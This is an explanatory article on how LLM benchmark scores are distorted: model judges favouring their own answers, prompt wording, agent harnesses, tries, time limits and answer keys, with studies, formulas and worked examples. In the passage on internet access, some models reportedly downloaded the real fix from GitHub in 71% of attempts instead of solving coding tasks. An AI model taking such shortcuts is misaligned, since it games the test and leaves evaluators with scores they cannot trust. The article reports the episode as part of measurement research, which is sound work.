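A developer can change a model's formatting far more easily than its knowledge, so style bias gives developers an easy way to gain points. Soumik tried nine ways to reduce bias in judges, and the best one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant, so a tester can't assume that a fix for one judge will work for another.

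### When a model deserves its own vote

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A strong model should often pick its own answer, so counting how often a judge does so is not enough alone to show self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the deserved part from the undeserved part with a formula:

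bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better, u is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and d is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term is credit the judge's answers didn't earn, and the second is credit they earned but didn't get.

Suppose a model's answers are better than a rival's on 80 questions out of 100. As a judge, it votes for its own answer on 76 of those 80 and on 9 of the other 20. It picks itself 85% of the time when it should do so 80% of the time, so its bias is only 5 percentage points. The main concern is the 9 votes it didn't deserve, which are partly offset in that figure by the 4 it deserved but gave to the rival.

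To count how often a judge wrongly favours its own answer, a tester needs to know which answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, whose answers a program can check. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was deserved. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings with those of human experts and still found self-preference in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

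### Self-recognition as a possible cause

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) give the best-known explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They concluded that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models, training them further on a narrow task, self-preference rose linearly with the ability to recognise their own text. Their experiments also ruled out some simple alternative explanations.

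Self-preference has at least two other possible explanations. One is that judges may favour text that is predictable to them, and a model's own text usually is. This would produce self-preference even if the judge could not identify the text's author.

The other explanation is that the judge and the model it grades make the same mistakes. A commenter discussing the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a judge checking an answer has to work out the question again. A second copy of the same model is likely to reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, and mark the answer correct, as a person checking their own work would.

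The explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the author's name and paraphrasing the text might stop a judge from recognising its own answer, but they wouldn't stop it from repeating its own mistake.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues raised a more basic problem with earlier studies, which counted random choices as self-preference. A judge is most likely to favour its own answer undeservedly on questions that it got wrong, and these are often too hard for it. If it chooses at random, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time.

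Their control works as follows. The judge and a reference model both answer a question, and the researchers keep the cases in which the judge's answer is worse. They show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same reference answer, and record the vote again. The question is just as hard for the judge, but neither answer is now its own. The difference is:

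Δ(x) = s(x, own, reference) − s(x, other, reference)

Here x is the question and s is the probability of a vote for the first answer listed. The judge's remaining self-preference is the average of Δ over all these questions. If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities should be about equal and Δ close to zero.

The researchers applied this to 16 models on 9 datasets, repeating the experiments of four earlier papers. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

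The average hides large differences. In these examples the percentages are average probabilities of a vote for the worse answer, and the last column is the number of questions:

| Judge | Test | Own answer | Another model's answer | Difference in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Maths (MATH-500) | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading (QuALITY) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
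| Llama 3.1 8B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |

Qwen2.5 3B appeared to favour itself in 48% of cases, but it was slightly more likely to vote for another model's wrong answer than for its own. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by a wide margin, although that result is based on only 58 questions.

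The 89.6% is the average of the percentage reductions across experiments. Some reductions were over 100% because the judge voted for its own worse answers less often than for other models' worse answers. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which doesn't change the main conclusion.

The result may not apply to the judges that testers use today. Most of the models were small or several years old, and the remaining bias tended to be larger in bigger models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the bias on MMLU rose with each increase in size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest.

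Shared mistakes could explain some of the remaining effect, since another model's wrong answer may differ from the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

They also repeated the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. On one dataset, GPT-4 voted for the worse summary 47% of the time when it was its own and 70% of the time when it was another model's, the reverse of self-preference. But the labels for which summary was worse came from GPT-5. GPT-4 may disagree with them so often because it applies different standards, so this is weaker evidence than the results on maths or multiple-choice questions.

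The control can hide a judge's preference for its own model family, because the matching rule requires a replacement answer to have lost to the same reference but doesn't exclude answers from that family. If a Qwen judge favours the style of all Qwen models, it will also favour a Qwen replacement, and the subtraction will remove that preference along with the guessing.

### Self-preference with objective criteria

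Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, excluded the judge's relatives from the comparison. They studied rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that the judge checks one by one. In a coding test, each criterion was whether the program would pass a particular test, and the researchers could find out by running it. They measured:

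ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient to everyone also gets 1, because its leniency raises both shares.

On the coding test, most of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, so clear criteria were evidently not enough to prevent the problem. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, GPT-oss-120B's was about 6, and two Claude models had ratios between 1.7 and 1.8.

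The ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of the criteria and so made few mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20. Shared mistakes are also a natural explanation for code, because if GPT-5 misunderstood the task when it wrote the program, it may misunderstand it again when it checks the program.

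The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. Compliance with such instructions is easy to check, which leaves little room for favouritism. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria that often require judgment. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. The two Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on others'. Because no program can check these criteria, the researchers treated the panel's majority vote as correct, though it could be wrong.

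### The same medical answer under different judges

Ansari and colleagues avoided the need for a correct answer by comparing how different judges ranked the same text. For each answer they calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Every judge ranks the same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. A positive number means a model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did.

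All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7, in the middle of the list. A tester who used Sol as the only judge would have ranked it near the top.

Claude Opus 5's results show why the number of wins is a poor measure of self-preference. It preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, more than any other judge, but its rank bias was only 0.97. The other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so most of those wins were deserved. That ranking also limited its possible bias to about one place, so 0.97 was close to the maximum.

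Scores can also hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on the five-point scale than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against its own answers. This mismatch can happen when a judge scores every model's answers strictly.

This study provides some of the best evidence that self-preference can still be large in recent models. It doesn't show which judges were right, because the other seven could share a bias and doctors had not finished checking the rankings. It also doesn't separate self-preference from shared taste, since a model that favours caution in medicine will write cautious answers and rank cautious answers highly. The size of the effect depended on the task, and when the models held simulated conversations with patients,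 the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 places.

### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) tried to control for quality by pairing answers that were about equally good. Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within 0.25 points. They then asked 20 models to choose between their own answer and an equal one, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often each model picked its own answer both times.

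Inconsistent judges rarely pick the same answer twice, so the bias score subtracts a baseline measured on pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other end of the range, with 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no preference either way. This is evidence against the idea that judges generally recognise and reward their own work.

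The researchers intended the baseline to remove general preferences for a style or length, but it does less than that because it includes every pair of outside answers both ways round. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently, whatever the basis for the choice. A judge that likes and writes short answers would still appear to favour itself, and one that likes long answers but writes short ones would appear biased against itself. The results may reflect whether a model writes in the style it prefers as much as they reflect self-preference.

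The equal scores are also approximate. Three experts grouped answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method on 79.8% of a set of pairs chosen to be difficult.

### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, so none of the wording was their own. They then graded one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The models still had recognisable habits in what they chose, and a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection about half the time.

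Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The remaining self-preference was a negligible 0.003 points.

Adding labels restored the judges' self-preference. They scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. When the judges graded research proposals, the label also raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

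Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed the judges which model had written each medical answer. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The wording probably explains the difference. The phrase "your own" identifies the judge's answer directly, while a model name does so only if the judge recognises its own name. Naming the models also brings in the reputations of all the others.

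Most testers can avoid the label effect by leaving authorship out of the prompt. This is harder when a model revises its own work and the prompt has to refer to an earlier draft. But hiding the names may not prevent self-preference, since most of the medical effect appeared even when they were hidden.

### Comparing judges with voters

In September 2026 Arena compared model judges with its human voters and found that judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. This figure is relative, so if voters chose a model's answer 40% of the time, a judge choosing it 70% more often would choose it 68% of the time.

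The comparison allows for quality as voters see it, so a judge doesn't look biased merely for preferring its own answers when people prefer them too. But it can't show whether the voters were right. If a judge marks down a rival's answer for a factual error that voters missed, its vote for its own answer counts as self-preference. The same is true if voters favour a rival's chatty style and the judge doesn't. Whatever its cause, the gap between the judge's votes and the human votes is an error on a leaderboard meant to predict human votes, but it might not be one in a test of factual accuracy.

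Another recent experiment found little self-preference. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them grade the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own model family.

### What testers should make of this

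Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares the judge's own answers with. Roytburg and colleagues compared them with other models' equally bad answers under the same judge, and most of the effect disappeared. Ansari and colleagues compared the same answer under different judges, so their result still included any preference that affects both how a model writes and how it judges. Both findings can be true, since judges may rank their own text too high mainly because they favour that kind of text, whichever model wrote it.

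The evidence that recognition is the main cause is therefore weak. Explicit labels can change a judge's scores, but judges in the medical study favoured their own answers without labels, and showing the names didn't strengthen the effect. Shared taste and shared mistakes explain these results at least as well.

The advantage matters more to someone reading a leaderboard than its cause. A model that judges a leaderboard it also competes on may gain several places, as GPT-5.6 Sol would have, or lose some, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 might. The effect varies too much in direction and size between judges for any standard correction to work, and the error bars won't show it.

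The simplest precaution is to keep a model from judging comparisons that include itself or a closely related model. When that isn't practical, a panel of judges from different companies helps. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on IFEval without eliminating it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. But a judge from another company isn't always independent of the model it grades, because developers sometimes train a model on the judge's output.

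## How prompt wording and test settings move a score

A model's score depends on how the tester asks the questions as well as on who grades the answers. Two testers can give a model the same questions, grade its answers against the same key and still report scores several points apart, because they worded the instructions differently or ran the model in different software.

### One question in three templates

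Here is an invented multiple-choice question in three prompt templates:

| Template | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? A: Oxygen. B: Carbon dioxide. C: Nitrogen. D: Helium. Answer with the letter. |
| 2 (new layout) | Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? (1) Oxygen (2) Carbon dioxide (3) Nitrogen (4) Helium. Answer with the number. |
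| 3 (new order and phrasing) | Choose the gas that plants absorb for photosynthesis. A: Carbon dioxide. B: Helium. C: Oxygen. D: Nitrogen. Give the letter of your choice. |

A person who knows the answer would get it right under all three templates, but a model may do worse on one of them. If it rates oxygen and carbon dioxide about equally and favors whichever comes first, it will be wrong under template 1 and right under template 3.

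The scoring program may also miss a right answer because of its form. A program that looks for a single letter or digit will mark "carbon dioxide" wrong. In an extreme case from *Augur* (2026), a paper about software for rehearsing product and policy decisions, one fine-tuned model scored 73% with its usual prompt and 0% with a generic one. With the generic prompt, it proposed actions that weren't among the five the scoring program accepted. The test had only 11 cases, but the 0% clearly doesn't measure the model's judgment.

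A tester can fix a scoring program. If the model itself changes its answers, its score on any single template is partly luck.

### The first measurements

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that these changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. That maximum is a poor guide to an ordinary test, but the result made prompt sensitivity a standard complaint about benchmarks.

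Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' ranking. They proposed that testers use several prompts by default. Researchers also looked for one format that suited every model but found none. In the most striking example, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

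### Is the model at fault, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring methods used in most earlier work were to blame, rather than the models. They thought it would be odd for a bracket or a colon to confuse chatbots, which developers train on instructions in many different formats.

One way to get a model's answer is likelihood scoring. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write a reply. This can go wrong if the model would naturally have begun with "The answer is", because all the options are then unlikely as the next words. Another way is to have the model write a reply, then check it for an exact match or search it for a fixed pattern.

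Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the results both by rules like these and with a model judge. The judge graded each reply against the correct answer and accepted any wording that meant the same. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge.

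The rankings also became more stable. This table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Scoring by rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

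MATH's scoring program, which simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent, gave rankings as stable as the model judge's. A model judge is therefore not the only way to get stable rankings.

The GPQA-Diamond result supports the argument less well, because the correlation was only 0.50 even with the judge. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8, so the 0.50 is a rough figure, but it doesn't suggest a stable ranking.

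On the multiple-choice tests, switching from likelihood scoring to a judge also changes the model's task, because the model has to write a reply for the judge to grade, whereas it writes nothing under likelihood scoring. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own way. That is a good reason to avoid likelihood scoring, but it doesn't show that the program had been misreading correct replies.

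Hua and colleagues then had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 replies were either all right or all wrong, which they take as evidence that templates barely matter. For the other 27%, the reply was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, that figure was 48%.

Both readings are correct, because answers that become correct under a new template offset those that become incorrect when accuracy is averaged. In the ARC-Challenge sample, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for 14% of the questions, yet its overall accuracy hardly changed.

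So scoring faults probably caused most of the very large early effects, at least where the scoring was as crude as on ARC-Challenge. A smaller effect remains and is strongest on hard questions.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Replacing a rigid program with a model judge removes one source of prompt sensitivity but may add another, because the judge has a prompt too. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much judges' verdicts depend on their prompts by giving 25 judges 880 items from four existing datasets with human labels. The judges had to say whether a statement was true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, and pick the better of two responses.

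Each judge evaluated each item under two instructions that asked for the same decision. One wording for the factual task was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another asked whether the statement was accurate and asked for a one-word answer. The statement stayed the same.

A judge may also contradict itself when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeated the same instruction and subtracted:

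cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement with itself on one wording

A negative number means that rewording changes more verdicts than a plain repeat does. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for which response was better and 3.4 for relevance.

The researchers set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, but they chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Several judges came from the same developer and so were not independent evidence. Once the researchers allowed for this, only the losses in coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points.

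Coherence did worst largely because it was rated on a five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes on the full scale were by only one step. Asking a yes-or-no question can therefore make grades much more stable.

Changing the wording affected some judges much more than others. Llama 3 8B repeated its coherence rating every time when the wording stayed the same, but only 67% of the time when it changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate fell from 90% to 84%. GLM-5.2 repeated its rating on only 67% of identical requests, which left less room to fall, so its drop of just 5 points doesn't show that it was stable. Newer judges were not consistently more or less stable than older ones.

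These are changes in individual verdicts, and a benchmark score may move much less. Llama 3 8B's verdict changed on 11.6% of the factual statements when the wording changed, but the share of statements it accepted would shift by 11.6 percentage points only if all the changes were in the same direction.

It also doesn't apply directly to the judge that Hua and colleagues used, because that judge was given the correct answer and the judges in the factual task were not. Comparing a reply with a reference answer is easier, so rewording probably matters less for their judge. When Hua and colleagues replaced it with another company's judge on ARC-Challenge, the scores and their spread across templates stayed nearly the same.

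JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and nobody outside the research team checked that its paired instructions ask for the same judgment. The team also withdrew an earlier version in which one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, making every judge look inconsistent. A tester who rewords a prompt in good faith could easily make the same mistake.

### Newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested whether larger models had outgrown the problem. They changed the wording of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. This table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original wording to the worst variant of each kind:

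| Model | Paraphrase | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Typos and split or merged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 21.6 | 9.4 |

The typos in the last column are more typical of careless users than of testers, who rarely publish a benchmark full of them. Paraphrases and extra characters are closer to the choices testers make. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 points to either, but GPT-5 lost almost 6 points to a paraphrase. These are the worst results in each group, so a tester who picks a reasonable template should usually see a smaller drop.

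A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Changes to quotation marks and line breaks had the largest effect. The six models were three sizes of Qwen and three Llama models of very different strength, so some of the changes in ranking presumably swapped models that ranked close together.

Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions:

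total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under every wording, 10 wrong under every wording, and 10 right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 85%, and the total variance of its right-or-wrong results is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The 10 unstable questions each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.025 over all 100 questions. Wording therefore accounts for about 20% of the variance.

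The share was about half for most of the open models in Brittlebench and above 25% for the two commercial models. These numbers sound worse than they are, because the model in the example could score exactly 85% under every wording if it missed different questions each time. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so the share includes any randomness in the model's answers.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found scores to be much more stable. On 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each stayed within 2 points whether the model received no special prompt, an expert role to play or a strict answer format. But the leading models got 97% to 99% of the questions right, which left few answers that a different prompt could change.

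GPT-5 was stable on this test but unstable in Brittlebench, where it ran with minimal reasoning. Reasoning only slightly reduced prompt sensitivity when Romanou and colleagues tested it on Claude Opus 4.5. Step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy, but typos and similar errors still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

All the answering models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. The results suggest that formatting is unlikely to shift the scores of today's leading models by 76 points, but could easily shift them by 2 or 3 points, the size of many gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard.

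Someone who wants a particular model to win can exploit even modest effects. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. By choosing from about 40 prompts per task, the researchers could rank any of the six first, including models that came last with the default prompt.

### The software around the model

In coding tests and other long tasks, the model works inside a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The harness is software that gives the model instructions and tools, feeds back the results and shortens the conversation when it gets too long. A leaderboard may list two models that ran in different harnesses, so part of the gap between their scores could come from the software.

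*HarnessTax* (2026), published in September by Arena with researchers from UC Berkeley, tested 21 combinations of model and harness, using the harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. Changing the harness barely affected the share of tasks a model solved, but the cost of reaching the same quality differed by up to a factor of five.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most such studies lack. They ran the same model in the same harness again with nothing changed, to see how much a score moves on its own. This table gives the percentage of tasks solved from SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the 45 hardest. Where there are two figures, the second is a rerun:

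| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

The harnesses are very different. For example, mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, while Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools and long instructions. Even so, most gaps within a row are 3 points or less, and DeepSeek's score moved by up to 1.8 points between runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with the same harness.

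The exceptions depend on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8 27B, apparently because it doesn't let a model continue when a reply hits the length limit. But it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the hardest tasks.

An average difference near zero can also hide large, opposite effects on different kinds of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's own harness with a neutral one on 80 private tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The overall difference was 1.25 points, but Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks that involved existing code and almost 24 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and says it needs a new test.

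Other researchers think harnesses matter much more. *How good is your harness?* analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found that picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that when the leading models are close in ability, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks.

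Much of this disagreement comes from which harnesses and models each study includes. Liu and Han used three mature products, while wider comparisons can include harnesses that don't fit the test. In one study Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The choice of models also matters. A harness that adds 3 points to one model can reverse the order of two models that are 2 points apart, but 3 points is small compared with the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

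*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the paper introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. In its own comparison, *The Scaffold Effect* found gaps of 0 to 8 points between harnesses, most of them within the margin of error. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 12 points only half the time, so many published harness gains may be noise.

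A harness does make a large difference when it has to compensate for a tight limit on how much text a model can take in at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The model solved 43 of 169 coding tasks with the full conversation in order, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and stepped in if the work stalled.

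The choice of software can affect judges too. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge directly and then through an agent harness, which sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over the temperature. The judge's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

### Tries, time, tools and effort

The number of tries can change a score more than any of this. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

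1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 60% on one try and about 94% if one success in three tries is enough. Real models gain less, because they solve some tasks almost every time and others never. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on long AI research tasks in three harness settings. On a scale of 0 to 1, the best of three tries differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, while the average of three differed by up to 0.055. The models ranked in the same order on both measures, but one model's best score can't be fairly compared with another's average.

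A time limit can turn finished work into a failure. Arjmandi found that 22 of the 81 runs cancelled at the limit had already produced code that passed the tests. The tester decides whether to count those runs as solved, and either choice is defensible.

Internet access can matter even more. In early runs where Liu and Han allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. If they hadn't, this seemingly harmless setting would have made the scores measure searching rather than coding.

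Reasoning effort varies between columns of the same table. According to the notes to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, most of the scores for rival models come from the rivals themselves. The company uses their results at maximum effort where they exist, and the best available results otherwise. This is a fair attempt at a level comparison, but a model at maximum effort may still be compared with one at lower effort.

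### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, four companies released models within days of each other, and all four models have published scores on the coding test DeepSWE. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The scores look like a single ranking, with Meta's model first.

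No single tester ran all four under the same conditions. Google and Meta tested their own models and took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. For another test, OpenAI's table repeats a row of four numbers from Anthropic's announcement, which strongly suggests copying. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the conditions match. But a company may tune the set-up for its new model and then compare the result with older scores that its rivals got at lower effort.

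AutomationBench scores show how much the set-up can matter. Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but readers can't tell which from the published tables.

Both companies put Opus 5 ahead of Sol, one by 7.3 points and the other by 3.6, even though each model's score differed by more than 20 points between the two tables. But a third company could announce a lead of 20 points without having a better model if it took its rival's score from Anthropic and ran its own model under Meta's conditions.

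### A ranking that changes when the models don't

The answer key is also a test setting that can change a score. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) showed this in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, an audit they preregistered in October. The audit covered relation-extraction programs, which read a document and list facts such as who was born where. They kept every program's output fixed and changed only how they scored it.

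One study measured how much better each program did on facts stated in one sentence than on facts spread over several, a gap that papers in this field report as evidence of ability. Under the original answer key, one program's gap was 0.031 larger than another's, and the confidence interval excluded zero. When the same answers were scored with a revised key, which added correct facts that the original had missed, that program's gap was 0.005 smaller than the other's, which is effectively a tie.

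Of 57 such comparisons, 13 reversed. Ten of the 13 came from the same decision, whether to use one fixed cut-off for accepting a program's guesses or let each program use its own. This is better evidence that one careless choice can reverse many comparisons than that rankings are fragile everywhere. The audit's analysis of reversals was also exploratory, and the programs were retrained copies that scored below the published versions. Changes to the output format moved the results by at most 0.003.

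Lu and colleagues also prove a simple rule that applies to any benchmark. The order of two models can't reverse if:

lead under one setting > shift in model A's score + shift in model B's score

If model A leads model B by 6 points, and a new template moves A's score by at most 2 points and B's by at most 3, A stays ahead because the gap can shrink by at most 5 points. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 led by 7.3 points under Anthropic's conditions, but the two models' scores shifted by 23.4 and 27.1 points, so the lead was too small to guarantee that the order would hold. Opus 5 stayed ahead because both scores moved in the same direction.

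### Reporting more than one template

The remedy for wording is to run several templates and report the average and the spread. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across reasonable templates, and the sampling error from the choice of questions is 1.3 points, about what a test with 1,000 questions gives. If the templates are a random sample of the reasonable ones, the standard error of the average is:

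standard error = √(template spread² / number of templates + sampling error²)

With one template, the standard error is √(16 + 1.69), or about 4.2 points. An error bar based only on the questions would be 1.3 points. With ten templates on the same questions, the standard error falls to √(1.6 + 1.69), or about 1.8. Using 100 templates lowers it only to about 1.4, because the error from the questions remains.

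Whether using more templates is worth the money depends on the spread in scores between them. If the spread is half a point, as Hua and colleagues found for Gemma-2 with a model judge, going from one template to ten reduces the standard error only from 1.4 points to 1.3. If it is 28 points, as it was with likelihood scoring, ten templates still leave an error of about 9 points, and the tester should fix the scoring first. Trying three or four templates on part of the test is a cheap way to get a rough estimate of the spread.

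A tester can use ten templates in a single run by giving each of the 1,000 questions one of the ten at random, so that each template covers about 100 questions. The standard error of the overall score is still about 1.8 points. However, the tester can no longer see clearly how much scores vary between templates, since a score from 100 questions has a sampling error of about 4 points by itself.

PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues (2024), estimates the distribution of a model's accuracy across prompt templates without running every combination of question and template. A tester can then report, for instance, the median score and the range that covers most templates.

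A tester comparing two models should use the same templates for both. A template that lowers both scores by 3 points doesn't change the gap between them. The gap changes only when a template affects one model more than the other, and that change may be much smaller than the 4-point spread.

Some researchers prefer to report the worst score across templates, as a lower bound on what the model can do. This suits someone who needs the model to work for every user. But the worst score from 40 templates will usually be lower than the worst from 10, so two such scores are comparable only if the testers used the same number of templates.

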